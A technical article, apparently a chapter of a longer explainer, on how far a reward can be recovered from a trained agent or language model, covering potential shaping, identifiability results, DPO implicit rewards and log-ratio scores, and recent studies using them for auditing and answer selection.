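Going home still earns 1 in total, picking up and delivering still earns 2, and picking up and dropping still earns 0, even though picking up the parcel now looks very attractive and delivering it looks like a punishment. The policy is the same too. Delivering beats dropping by 2 in both columns, so once the robot holds the parcel, it delivers it 88% of the time. The soft value of holding the parcel falls from 2.13 to −2.87, but the extra 5 for picking it up offsets this, so the robot still picks it up 76% of the time.

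Someone who read the right-hand column as a list of motives would conclude that the robot likes collecting parcels and dislikes delivering them, and they could not refute that conclusion by watching the robot on this shift, however long they watched.

The halfway-point example in the previous section is also a case of shaping, with a potential of 100 at the halfway point and 0 elsewhere.

### All the rewards that fit

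Shaping is the only freedom left in the robot's case, and the formula for a soft-optimal policy shows why. Write $V(s)$ for the soft value of a state. The probability of an action is then $\exp\big((Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) - V(s))/\alpha\big)$, and when each action has one known result, $Q_{\text{soft}}(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma V(s')$. Taking logs and rearranging gives

$$r(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a|s) + V(s) - \gamma V(s').$$

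The observer knows $\pi$ but not $V$. Cao and colleagues prove that any function can serve as $V$. Each choice determines exactly one reward, and the observed policy is optimal for that reward. The rewards that fit the policy are therefore $\alpha \log \pi$ and every reward that shaping can produce from it.

Setting $V$ to zero everywhere gives the reward $\alpha \log \pi$, for which any model $\pi$ is optimal. The robot then gets −1.41 for going home, −0.28 for picking up the parcel, −0.13 for delivering it and −2.13 for dropping it. The three possible totals are each 2.41 lower than before. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) calls this reward "myopic" because every state has the same value under it, so the agent has no reason to look beyond its next action.

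Which parts of the reward stay undetermined depends on the type of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) prove what each common type leaves undetermined, assuming unlimited data and, where choices are noisy, a known temperature. The table gives their results for environments like text, where each action has one known outcome.

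| Data | Changes to the reward that the data can't detect |
|---|---|
| Policy under Boltzmann choice or maximum causal entropy | Potential shaping |
| Runs sampled from such a policy | Potential shaping, and any change in places no run can reach |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| Total reward of every complete run | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start, and any change in places no run can reach |
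| Noisy comparisons between complete runs | Shaping with the same potential at every starting point, and any change in places no run can reach |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of runs | None that affects a possible step |

When an action has random results, the policy also leaves open how the reward is divided among them. Reward can move from one possible result to another without changing the policy, as long as the action's average reward stays the same. This happened on the slippery grid in the previous section.

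The rows on comparisons concern people who judge behaviour, as raters do in RLHF. Noise in their judgements helps show how large a difference in reward is. If a rater prefers one run to another 99% of the time, the two rewards differ by about 4.6, whereas a rater who never made a mistake would reveal only which run has the higher reward. Skalse and colleagues point out that noiseless comparisons therefore carry less information than noisy ones, although this relies on the noise having exactly the assumed form.

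### Exact optimality and unknown temperature

The same point explains why exact optimality leaves much more of the reward open than Boltzmann choice does. An exactly optimal robot would always pick up the parcel and deliver it. The observer learns that delivering beats dropping, and that picking up and delivering together beat going home. This gives the observer two inequalities instead of the two equations it got from the noisy robot. The reward for going home could be 1.99 or minus a million. The observer can't even tell whether going home is better than picking up the parcel and dropping it, because the robot never does either.

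Skalse and Abate compare rewards by how they rank policies. If the robot follows Boltzmann choice or maximum causal entropy, every reward that fits its policy ranks all possible policies in the same order. If the robot is exactly optimal, rewards that fit its policy can rank policies differently in every environment with more than one state or more than two actions. If it also has several equally good actions and always takes the same one, the data don't show that the others are just as good, so the inferred reward may even have the wrong set of optimal policies.

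An unknown temperature matters much less, because it only rescales the reward, as $\beta$ did in the example with three completions. It adds one unknown to the $n$ that shaping leaves and doesn't affect the ranking of policies.

For a language model trained with a KL penalty, the temperature is $\beta$, and any difference between the model and the reference policy rules out a reward of zero everywhere. Such a reward is always consistent with exact optimality, but under the KL objective it would leave the model identical to the reference policy.

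### What stays open for a language model

A KL penalty is an entropy bonus plus a known payment of $\beta \log \pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each token, so these results carry over to language models with one substitution. Without discounting, the token-level rewards that fit a trained model are

$$r(s,a) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a|s)} + V(s) - V(s'),$$

where $s$ is the text so far, $s'$ is the text with token $a$ added, and $V$ is again any function that is zero once the answer is complete. Adding this up over a completion leaves the log-ratio for the whole completion plus $V(x)$, the value at the prompt. This is the constant $c(x)$ in the log-ratio formula.

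Rewards for different prompts are therefore not comparable. Suppose a recovered reward gives −2 for refusing a question about drug doses and −0.5 for refusing one about picking locks. These values do not show that training discouraged the first refusal more, because adding 10 to the reward for every completion of the drug question would fit the model equally well and reverse their order. An auditor can instead compare the gaps between completions of the same prompt. If refusing scores 3 less than answering on one prompt and 1 less on the other, every reward that fits the model has those same gaps, provided that $\beta$ was the same for both prompts and training reached its optimum.

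The gap in the evidence often originates in the preference data. Raters in RLHF usually compare two completions of the same prompt, and Rafailov and colleagues note that any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt then cancels out of the predicted preference. The data therefore don't determine how scores for one prompt should relate to scores for another. In the reward model, that relation comes from how the network generalises.

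Credit can also move between tokens. Suppose a prompt asks for something dangerous, and the reference policy opens with "Sorry" or "Sure" equally often. It then refuses 80% of the time after "Sorry" and 20% after "Sure". For simplicity, the rest of the answer counts as a single token. The developers give a reward of 1 at the end for a refusal and 0 otherwise, with $\beta = 1$. At the optimum, the log-ratios of the refusals are as follows.

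| Answer | Opening word | Rest of the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry", then refuses | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.38 |
| "Sure", then refuses | −0.32 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

Both refusals correctly get the same total, 0.38, which is the true reward of 1 minus the prompt's value of 0.62. But colouring each token by its log-ratio would suggest that the developers rewarded "Sorry" and penalised "Sure", when their reward depended on neither word. "Sorry" gets credit because it makes a refusal more likely. Rafailov and colleagues derive the general rule that a token's log-ratio is its true reward plus the change in value when the token is added to the text.

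Shaping can even reverse which of two alternative tokens has the higher immediate reward. The robot's reward for picking up the parcel was lower than its reward for going home before shaping, and higher afterwards. The policy does determine the difference between two tokens' rewards when expected future reward is included.

The third problem is very unlikely completions. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove a general version of the result for runs of limited length, including runs with continuous states and actions. Two rewards lead to the same distribution over runs exactly when they differ only by potential shaping and changes to steps that have probability zero. In theory, those zero-probability steps hardly matter for a language model, because it gives every token some probability, which leaves little more than the steps that follow prompts nobody sends.

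In practice it covers much more. Suppose the reference policy gives a completion a probability of 1%, and an auditor draws 10,000 samples from the trained model and never sees it. The trained model's probability for that completion is then very likely below 0.03%, which puts its implicit reward below about $-3.5\beta$. Samples give no lower bound on the reward of an unseen completion, so it could be $-4\beta$ or $-400\beta$.

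An auditor who can read the model's probabilities can compute a completion's implicit reward, but the number may not be meaningful. Raising a completion's probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion adds $6.9\beta$ to its implicit reward, yet the completion would still appear only about once in a billion samples. Training almost certainly never sampled or scored it. This is a problem for auditors because the outputs they worry about most are often very rare.

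### Watching the agent somewhere else

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity about the reward into two kinds. The first is only a choice of scale and zero point. If an agent is exactly optimal and its rewards depend on the state, doubling every reward or adding 1 to all of them never changes its behaviour in any environment. They call the second kind *experimental* unidentifiability, because a further experiment can remove it.

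Their example is an agent that always takes the shortest path through a maze to a square $x$. Perhaps only $x$ has a reward, or perhaps a second square, $y$, has a smaller one and the agent passes through it whenever that adds no steps. Moving the walls helps tell these explanations apart. In one new maze, the agent's route shows that $y$ also has a reward. In another, the agent goes to $y$ when $x$ is at least 11 steps away and $y$ is at most 4, which shows roughly how the two rewards compare.

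If the experimenter can design any environment, a few are enough to estimate the agent's reward. Amin and Singh begin with a knockout tournament, in which they pair up the states and let the agent either stay where it is or move to its partner, which reveals the better of the two. Each round halves the candidates for the best state, and a similar tournament finds the worst. In every other state, the agent then chooses between staying and a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent, which gives the state's reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The experimenter can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states. For 1,000 states and a precision of one part in a thousand, the method needs about thirty environments.

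Amin and Singh acknowledge that nobody has this much control in reality. They also simulated an experimenter who can only build walls in a ten-by-ten grid, where one square has a reward of 10 and five have a reward of 1. With a single maze, the largest error in any square's reward averaged more than 5, even under the best of the many settings they tried.

Noisy agents make identification easier. Cao and colleagues show that, if the temperature is known, two environments or two discount factors are usually enough to identify the reward up to a single constant. In the robot example, the original and shaped rewards predict the same behaviour when there is no discounting. Suppose the observer also watches a second robot with the same rewards and a discount factor of 0.5. The original rewards predict that it will pick up the parcel 52% of the time, and the shaped ones predict 93%. Shaping still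 adds the full potential of 5 when the robot picks up the parcel, but discounting halves the 5 subtracted at the next step, so the two no longer cancel.

In general, each agent's policy gives one equation for every state and action, and the two sets of equations contain the same rewards. Subtracting one set from the other removes the rewards and leaves only the two agents' values as unknowns. There are usually more equations than unknowns, but the two environments have to differ enough for the equations to be independent. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives an easily checked necessary and sufficient condition for this, and extends it to rewards built from known features. It also shows that data from several experts can be enough to train an optimal agent for a new environment even when the data don't identify the reward.

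Environments that barely differ are of little use in practice. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may then have a unique solution that is very sensitive to small errors in the estimated policies.

### What an auditor can use

Most of these methods are hard to apply to a language model. Developers usually don't discount rewards within an answer, and only they could train a second copy of the model on the same reward with a different discount factor. Nobody can change the rules for adding a token to a text either.

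Comparing several models trained on the same reward with different values of $\beta$ reveals the ratios between those values. It also tests the behavioural assumption, because the models' implicit rewards should be proportional within each prompt. But adding the same constant to the reward of every completion of a prompt changes none of the models, so comparing more of them can't determine that constant.

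An agent that browses the web or runs code looks more promising, because an auditor can change how the tools respond. But the theorems assume the agent adapts optimally to each new environment. A mouse can learn a new maze by exploring it, whereas a language model with fixed weights has the same probabilities after the same text, whatever the tools would have done next. Secretly changing the consequences of an action therefore gives no new information about why the model takes it. The auditor has to retrain the model in the new environment, or tell it about the change and assume that it will plan accordingly. Telling the model assumes that it pursues something, which may be what the auditor is trying to find out. Højmark and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind when they used invented documents to change what the model expected its grader to reward.

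Another approach assumes that the reward for a step is the same whenever it occurs. Cao and colleagues show that this assumption can identify the reward from runs of limited length, but only if the agent can return to its starting state. Otherwise, a constant can be added to the starting state's rewards without affecting anything else. A language model doesn't meet this condition, because its text only gets longer and never returns to the prompt.

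The remaining option is to restrict the form of the reward, which is easy to do but needs support from outside the model's behaviour. If the auditor knows that the reward arrived only at the last token, as in classical RLHF, then shaping cannot add anything to earlier tokens. The potential must therefore be the same throughout an answer, which leaves only one unknown constant for each prompt. One known score can determine that constant. For instance, if the developers' code gives an empty answer a reward of zero, the auditor can measure the reward of every other completion of the prompt relative to it. On maths problems where right answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the auditor can also work out $\beta$ from the gap between them.

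Assuming that the reward is built from a few weighted features, such as politeness and length, is a stronger restriction. The auditor can estimate the weights from completions of the same prompt and then apply them across prompts, but only for features that vary between those completions. Prompt length, for example, does not vary, so the auditor cannot estimate its weight from any amount of data. For rewards of this kind, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour identify exactly which combinations of weights cannot be learned at all from demonstrations, and show that this set is the same whatever the true weights are. The squared error in the other combinations shrinks in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations.

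### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Whether this ambiguity matters depends on what the reward is for. Skalse and colleagues count it as harmless if every reward that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use.

Training the reference model to the optimum with the same $\beta$ will reproduce the original trained model, whichever reward in the set is used. More generally, most of the data in the table are enough to find an optimal policy in the environment they came from.

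This result depends on agents discounting exponentially or not at all, and people often do neither. *Hyperbolic* discounting, which fits human behaviour better, divides a reward $t$ steps away by $1 + kt$ for some constant $k$. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone deciding whether to join a gym. Joining has a reward of $-1$, exercising $-16$ and the benefits $30$, each one step after the last. With $k = 1$, the plan is initially worth $-1 - 8 + 10 = 1$, so the person joins. Exercising is then worth $-16 + 15 = -1$, so they don't exercise. Skalse and Abate prove that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't contain enough information to find the correct optimal policy. This is a problem for anyone inferring a reward from human demonstrations, though not for someone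 studying a chatbot trained without discounting.

Choosing the best of several complete answers to one prompt also passes the test, because the prompt's constant is the same for all of them. Choosing between half-finished answers fails it. In the example of the dangerous request, "Sorry" and "Sure" have the same score so far under the developers' reward, but the log-ratio is higher for "Sorry". A filter that keeps every answer with a reward above zero also fails if it covers many prompts, because which answers it keeps would depend on constants that nobody measured.

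Using the reward in a different environment is riskier still. Skalse and colleagues prove that if an action's results have different probabilities in the new environment, a reward that fits the old data perfectly can give that action any average reward. The theorem applies to rewards that depend on where an action leads. Skalse and Abate add that after any change in the transition probabilities, even in one state, two rewards that both fit the old data can rank policies in almost opposite orders. A chatbot that writes a single answer avoids this problem, but it will receive new prompts. The old data contain nothing about those prompts, so the reward for answering them depends on how the fitted network generalises.

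The economist Robert Lucas, cited by Cao and colleagues, raised a version of this worry in 1976. He argued that people change their decision rules when economic policy changes, so patterns in their past behaviour are a poor guide to the effects of a new policy. Predicting how they will respond requires knowing the rewards they actually face, and a reward that only reproduces their old behaviour may not be enough.

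Reading the reward as a description of motives fails the test most clearly. Whether delivering a parcel earns 2 or −3 makes no difference to imitating the delivery robot, but the answer to whether the robot likes delivering parcels depends on it. The safest findings to report are those that hold for every reward in the set. For the robot, delivering the parcel is always worth 2 more than dropping it, and a shift with a delivery is always worth 1 more than going straight home. For a language model, the findings that hold are the differences in reward between complete answers to the same prompt.

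## Computing a reward from a language model's probabilities

Anyone who can get log-probabilities from both the trained model and its reference can compute the difference in reward between two answers to the same prompt. The reference is ideally the checkpoint saved just before the training stage under study. The analyst runs the prompt and each answer through both models and adds up the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens. Subtracting the reference's total from the trained model's gives the log-ratio, and multiplying this by $\beta$ gives the implicit reward. An analyst who doesn't know $\beta$ can set it to 1. These rewards are comparable only between answers to the same prompt.

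Suppose a short answer has a log-probability of −9 under the trained model and −8 under the reference, while a longer answer has −12 and −15 respectively. The trained model is about 20 times as likely to give the short answer. But the log-ratios are −1 and 3, so the longer answer's implicit reward is higher by $4\beta$.

Both models have to receive identical tokens, including the hidden markers that show where the user's message ends. If they divide text into tokens differently, the analyst can compare their totals for whole answers but not their scores for every token. (Some methods need no reference and read a reward from a single model trained by imitation, which the next section covers.)

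The right reference is often unavailable, because developers rarely release intermediate checkpoints. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, measured the effect of using the wrong one. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model, to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. For each of 64 new puzzles, they sampled 128 attempts and used the average log-ratio to pick one. With the true reference, the model before this training, they picked a successful attempt every time. Their picks beat random selection by only 4.1 percentage points when they used the model's base version as the reference instead. Mixing the weights of the base and final models produced a substitute reference that closed about 60% of the gap.

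### Direct preference optimisation

The implicit reward came into wide use through direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023).

For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$ to the same prompt $x$, the reward model in RLHF minimises $-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. DPO replaces each reward in this loss with the log-ratio formula. The unknown constant is the same for both answers, so it cancels:

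$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

The remaining terms in the loss are probabilities that the two models can compute. Each training step raises the log-probability of the preferred answer relative to that of the rejected one, although both can fall. The step is scaled by a weight, which is larger the worse the implicit reward currently ranks the pair. At the start, the model and the reference are identical, so both implicit rewards are zero and the weight is 0.5. The weight falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is higher by 2, and rises to 0.88 when it is lower by 2. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without these weights could make the model degenerate.

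In tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising posts and answering single questions, and it was much simpler to run. Within two years, surveys devoted to DPO had appeared, such as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025).

Rafailov and colleagues prove that any reward can be written as some model's log-ratio to the reference plus a constant for each prompt. Restricting the reward to a log-ratio therefore loses only that constant.

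When a model is trained with DPO, the loss is computed from the log-ratio and there is no other reward, so the formula holds by construction even if training stopped early. How well the log-ratio represents the raters' preferences depends on the fit. For a model trained with RLHF, the same calculation estimates the scores of a separate reward model, and the estimate is reliable only if training came close to the optimum.

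The sign of an implicit reward is easy to misread in either case. If the reference writes many answers to a prompt, their average implicit reward is

$$\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} = -\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi),$$

which is negative whenever the two models differ. With the three completions A, B and C from earlier, it is −0.12.

Developers often fine-tune a model on the preferred answers first, then use the result as the reference for DPO. In *From r to Q\**, Rafailov and colleagues point out that the preferred answers then resemble the reference's own, so their average implicit reward has to fall during training. When they trained Pythia 2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected summaries both fell, while the gap between them widened. A negative implicit reward for helpful answers is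 therefore no evidence that training discouraged helpfulness. To judge that, an analyst needs to compare it with the implicit reward for unhelpful answers to the same prompt.

### Scores for single tokens

As with "Sorry" and "Sure" in the previous section, a token's log-ratio is not its reward. A smaller example shows what it measures instead.

A model answers with two tokens, each 0 or 1, and the reference policy makes all four answers equally likely. The answer "11" gets a reward of 1 after the second token, and the other three get 0. With $\beta = 1$, the exponentials of the four rewards are 2.72, 1, 1 and 1, and their average is 1.43. The soft value at the prompt is the log of this average, 0.36. At the optimum, the trained model answers "11" with probability $0.25 \times 2.72/1.43 \approx 0.48$ and gives each of the others about 0.17.

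It therefore starts 65% of its answers with a 1, and 73% of those continue with another 1. Both probabilities are 50% under the reference. The two log-ratios are $\log(0.65/0.5) \approx 0.26$ and $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$.

| Answer | True reward | First token's log-ratio | Second token's log-ratio | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1 | 0.26 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.26 | −0.62 | −0.36 |
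| 01 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |
| 00 | 0 | −0.36 | 0 | −0.36 |

Each total equals the true reward minus 0.36. But in "11", the first 1 has a score of 0.26 even though it received no reward, and the second has a score of only 0.38 even though it received the whole reward.

The token scores are *advantages*. A token's advantage is its soft Q-value minus the soft value of the text before it, or roughly how much better the token is than expected at that point. The first 1 raises the soft value from 0.36 to $\log\big((2.72+1)/2\big) \approx 0.62$, because a second 1 would now earn the reward. The rise of 0.26 is the first token's advantage. The second 1 earns the reward of 1, so its advantage is 1 − 0.62 = 0.38.

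The two answers with one wrong digit, "10" and "01", also have different scores, although both earn zero reward. The log-ratios place the loss on the second token of "10" and on the first token of "01". After a first 0, the second token makes no difference to the reward, so both possible second tokens have an advantage of zero. The log-ratios are therefore useful for finding where an answer went wrong, but not for working out what the developers rewarded.

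Rafailov and colleagues looked for this pattern in the model they had trained to summarise Reddit posts. They took a correct summary of a post about negotiating a job offer and altered it so that the offer was $250,000 instead of $38,000 and the job was a management position. The token log-ratios changed mainly at the altered words, even though the model had learned only from comparisons of whole summaries. The team describes this evidence as qualitative and calls for larger studies.

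They also show that searching for the most probable answer under a trained model amounts to searching for the highest reward after the KL penalty. Keeping the five most probable partial summaries at each step, rather than one, raised the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4. Keeping more than five made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate. The researchers interpret the extra length as a sign of over-optimisation. An answer with an extremely high implicit reward may therefore exploit an error in that reward.

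### When the environment is random

The intermediate soft values cancel in the table's totals because the soft value after one token is also the soft value before the next. This cancellation fails for an agent whose actions have unpredictable results.

Suppose an agent has to buy an item and can visit one of two shops, which the reference policy chooses equally often. Shop A has the item in stock half the time, and shop B never does. If the item is there, the agent buys it and earns a reward of 1. With $\beta = 1$, visiting shop A has a soft Q-value of 0.5, and the trained agent goes there 62% of the time, so the visit has a log-ratio of 0.22. The agent makes no further choices, so the total for the run is 0.22 whether or not the item was in stock. But the reward is 1 if it was in stock and 0 if it wasn't, so adding a constant for the prompt to the total can't give the correct reward in both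 cases.

Oh and colleagues derive the general formula for the reward of a run:

$$R_{\text{run}} = \beta\,(\ell_0 + \ell_1 + \dots) + \sum_t \Big(V(s_t) - \mathbb{E}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]\Big).$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the log-ratio of the action at step $t$, and $V(s_t)$ is the soft value just before that action. If each action has one possible result, the expected next value equals the actual next value, and the last sum reduces to the soft value at the start. If results are random, the difference between the expected and actual next values remains at each step. The two models' probabilities don't contain these differences.

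The link between log-ratio and advantage still holds, because the soft Q-function averages over everything that might happen after an action. In the example, 0.22 correctly measures the decision to visit shop A, which was good even on days when the shelf was empty. Oh and colleagues therefore use the log-ratio, which they call the *progress advantage*, to score an agent's decisions instead of trying to recover the reward.

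They paired public models with earlier checkpoints, usually the base versions, and scored runs on tasks such as online shopping and customer service. In one test, a model made eight attempts at each task and only the highest-scoring attempt counted. Across four benchmarks, this raised the average success rate of Gemma4-4B from 33.1% to 38.8%, and that of Qwen3.5-9B from 54.7% to 62.1%. Always picking the best attempt would have given 45.4% and 67.5%. Reward models that others had trained for similar purposes did little better than chance, reaching at most 33.6% and 54.9%.

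These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance because Oh and colleagues tried 25 ways of combining token scores into a score for the run and reported the best one for each setting. With one fixed combination, the method still ranked first of eight at choosing attempts, but they had selected that combination on the same benchmarks.

Another test measured how well the scores predicted which customer-service runs would succeed, using the chance that a successful run outscores a failed one. On airline tasks, this chance averaged 0.78 for the scores, compared with 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 acting as a judge. On retail tasks, the judge did better, at 0.82 against 0.67. There were only 50 airline tasks, and the paper doesn't claim a statistically significant improvement on them.

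They also repeated the Sokoban experiment with FrozenLake, a game in which the player's intended move succeeds only 80% of the time. Even with the true reference, their picks fell far short of the best possible ones. We would expect this from the shop example, since the log-ratio reflects the player's decisions and not the slips that followed.

Their evidence supports using the log-ratio as a practical score more than treating it as an exact advantage. When the reference is a base model, the log-ratio reflects every later stage of training, including imitation. They also acknowledge that outsiders can hardly test whether a public model is close to the optimum of its training objective. Their claim that the result covers training with clipped updates is weaker still, because they show only that clipping keeps a model close to its reference, and a model can stay close without its log-ratios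 being proportional to advantages.

### The reward that would turn Gemma into Llama

The log-ratio formula applies even when neither model was trained from the other. If two models both give every answer some probability, the second is optimal for some reward with the first as its reference. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used the formula to compare Google's Gemma 2 models with Meta's Llama 3 models. No training run turned one into the other, so there is no training reward to recover, and the formula gives only a rationalising reward.

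They had first used ten leading open reward models, some built on Gemma and some on Llama, to score one-word answers to 54 versions of a question about the best or worst thing in the world. For the best thing, the Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", higher than the Gemma-based models did, and words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends", lower. Psychologists call these two groups of values *agency* and *communion*. The log-probabilities of the Gemma and Llama language models differed in the same way, including in versions with no instruction training.

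The log-ratio between a Gemma and a Llama model should then show which values separate them most. In practice, very unlikely outputs cause trouble again, because the raw log-ratio gives extreme scores to junk tokens that neither model would ever produce. Christian and colleagues correct for it by weighting each log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\log q - \log p),$$

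where $p$ is the token's probability under Gemma and $q$ its probability under Llama. A token whose probability goes from one in a trillion to one in a billion now scores about 0.000000003 instead of 6.9. A token whose probability goes from 0.2 to 0.4 has a log-ratio of only 0.69, but its weighted score is 0.21.

To check the correction, they fine-tuned a Gemma model to answer with ten words about authority, such as "obedience" and "hierarchy", and compared it with the original model using eight candidate scores. When the test prompts had the same chat formatting as the fine-tuning data, the weighted score and three others ranked all ten words in the top ten, but the plain log-ratio didn't. Without matching formatting, the weighted score was one of the two best, and they preferred it because swapping the models only changes its sign.

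They applied it to Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B with the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Of the 85,517 tokens the two models share, "Freedom" had the highest score. "Love" came second to last, ahead of only a formatting marker for bold text. They repeated this for 21 pairs of Gemma and Llama models with between 1 and 70 billion parameters. "Freedom" outscored "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally grew with model size.

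The pattern is consistent, but only for single-token answers to one kind of question. A formatting marker appears at the bottom of the list because this reward reflects every difference between the models, including how they lay out an answer.

The weighted score also has a drawback, because it is no longer a reward that explains the trained model's behaviour. The scores for completions A, B and C are −0.10, −0.10 and 0.22. Multiplying the reference probabilities by the exponentials of these scores and rescaling gives 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13, but the trained model's probabilities were 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The score is better understood as a measure of where two models visibly differ. It suits a summary of typical behaviour, but an auditor using it to look for a rare and dangerous output would miss it.

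Christian and colleagues also trained reward models from Gemma and Llama on identical preference data. The gap in values narrowed early in training but remained after 77,000 comparisons. Overcoming it took roughly 100,000 or more, and even then a similar gap remained between a Qwen model and the other two. A developer's reward model can therefore contain values that came from its base model and not from any rater, so an auditor who recovered that reward perfectly would still not know what the raters wanted.

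### Why implicit rewards generalise poorly

The log-ratio gives a number for any answer, including answers unlike anything in training. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes weaker generalisation as a trade-off for DPO's simplicity. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) try to explain this weaker generalisation in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*.

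They trained pairs of reward models from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The two reward models in each pair started from the same language model and used the same preference data and loss, differing only in how they computed the reward. One used the log-ratio, and the other used a separate output head that took the network's internal representation of the whole answer as input. They then measured how often each reward model ranked the better of two answers higher, which guessing would do 50% of the time.

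| Trained on | Tested on | Separate head | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New examples from the same dataset | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| General chat | The same examples, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | New examples from the same dataset | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | A different maths dataset | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

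The log-ratio does badly when the subject stays the same but the wording changes. When the subject changes, it does about as well as the separate head or better. Razin and colleagues leave the reason for this to future work.

In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of wording, the researchers trained both kinds of reward model on prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement. Four ways of agreeing were the preferred answers, and four ways of disagreeing were the rejected ones. Both kinds ranked these answers perfectly, even for new statements. When the researchers replaced the answers with paraphrases, the separate head was still right every time, but the log-ratio was right only about 2% of the time. This is far worse than guessing, because training had pushed the log-ratio's reward for the paraphrases in the wrong direction.

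Their explanation starts from the language model's output layer, where each token in the vocabulary has its own row of weights. Suppose answers are one token long and only this layer can change. Training on "Yes" over "No" then adjusts only the rows for those two tokens. If "Sure" and "Nope" never appear in training, their implicit rewards stay equal, and accuracy on that pair is 50% however long training lasts. A separate head instead applies one set of weights to every answer. If the network represents "Sure" much as it represents "Yes", raising the reward for one raises it for the other.

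The effect can reverse with longer answers. Razin and colleagues show that an update that raises the probability of a preferred answer can lower the probability of another answer with the same meaning, especially where the two use different words that could fill the same position.

They also prove that a log-ratio reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to produce them, contrary to a popular alternative explanation. That explanation relies on the fact that a log-ratio can only rise if the model becomes more likely to write the answer. But to put every correct answer at least $\delta$ above every incorrect one, the probability of answering correctly needs to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$, which may still leave it tiny. They tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. A log-ratio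 reward model distinguished valid cycles from invalid ones 99.3% of the time, slightly more often than the separate head, but the underlying model couldn't write a single valid cycle.

These experiments trained the log-ratio on fixed pairs of answers, as DPO does. Reinforcement learning trains a model on many more of its own answers, so the size of the problem may differ, although the output layer works the same way. If a model's implicit reward is higher for one answer than another, an auditor should at least score several paraphrases of both before concluding that the difference comes from their meaning.

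### Training on every prefix

Token scores have another weakness when the training data show only which complete answers are good. In the two-digit example, the totals for all four answers determine every token's score. But real training covers only a tiny fraction of the possible answers, so many ways of dividing a total among the tokens fit the data equally well. The network may then give high scores to formatting that happens to accompany correct answers.

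Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Unleashing Implicit Rewards*, address this by training on every *prefix*, meaning every partial answer from the first token up to some point. They sample solutions to maths and coding problems and check whether each final answer is right. For a prefix of $t$ tokens, they compute the average log-ratio so far:

$$\bar v(t) = \frac{\beta}{t}\sum_{i=1}^{t}\log\frac{\pi(y_i|s_i)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i|s_i)}.$$

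Training pushes this average above a set margin if the solution's final answer is correct and below the negative of that margin if it isn't. A sound first step in a failed solution therefore gets a "wrong" label. But the same step, or one like it, also occurs in solutions that succeed, so over many examples the score should reflect how often solutions that begin this way reach a correct answer.

They tested the method on ProcessBench, a benchmark for finding where a written maths solution goes wrong. Its solutions are formatted differently from those in their training data. With Qwen3-0.6B as the base model, prefix training reached an F1 score (a combined measure of accuracy, out of 100) of 39.1. A DPO-trained log-ratio scored 27.8, and a log-ratio trained to predict whether whole solutions were correct scored 25.4. On three other models, prefix training beat these two methods by 3 to 8 points.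 It also beat a strong explicit reward model, slightly on both Qwen models and by more on a small Llama.

Choosing the best of several complete solutions improved much less. The average accuracy with Qwen3-0.6B was 28.1%, compared with 26.3% for the DPO-trained log-ratio, and with Qwen3-8B the two were practically equal. This fits the diagnosis, since training on whole answers already constrains their totals. Giving more weight to early prefixes during training helped to locate errors, and giving more weight to late ones helped to choose between complete solutions.

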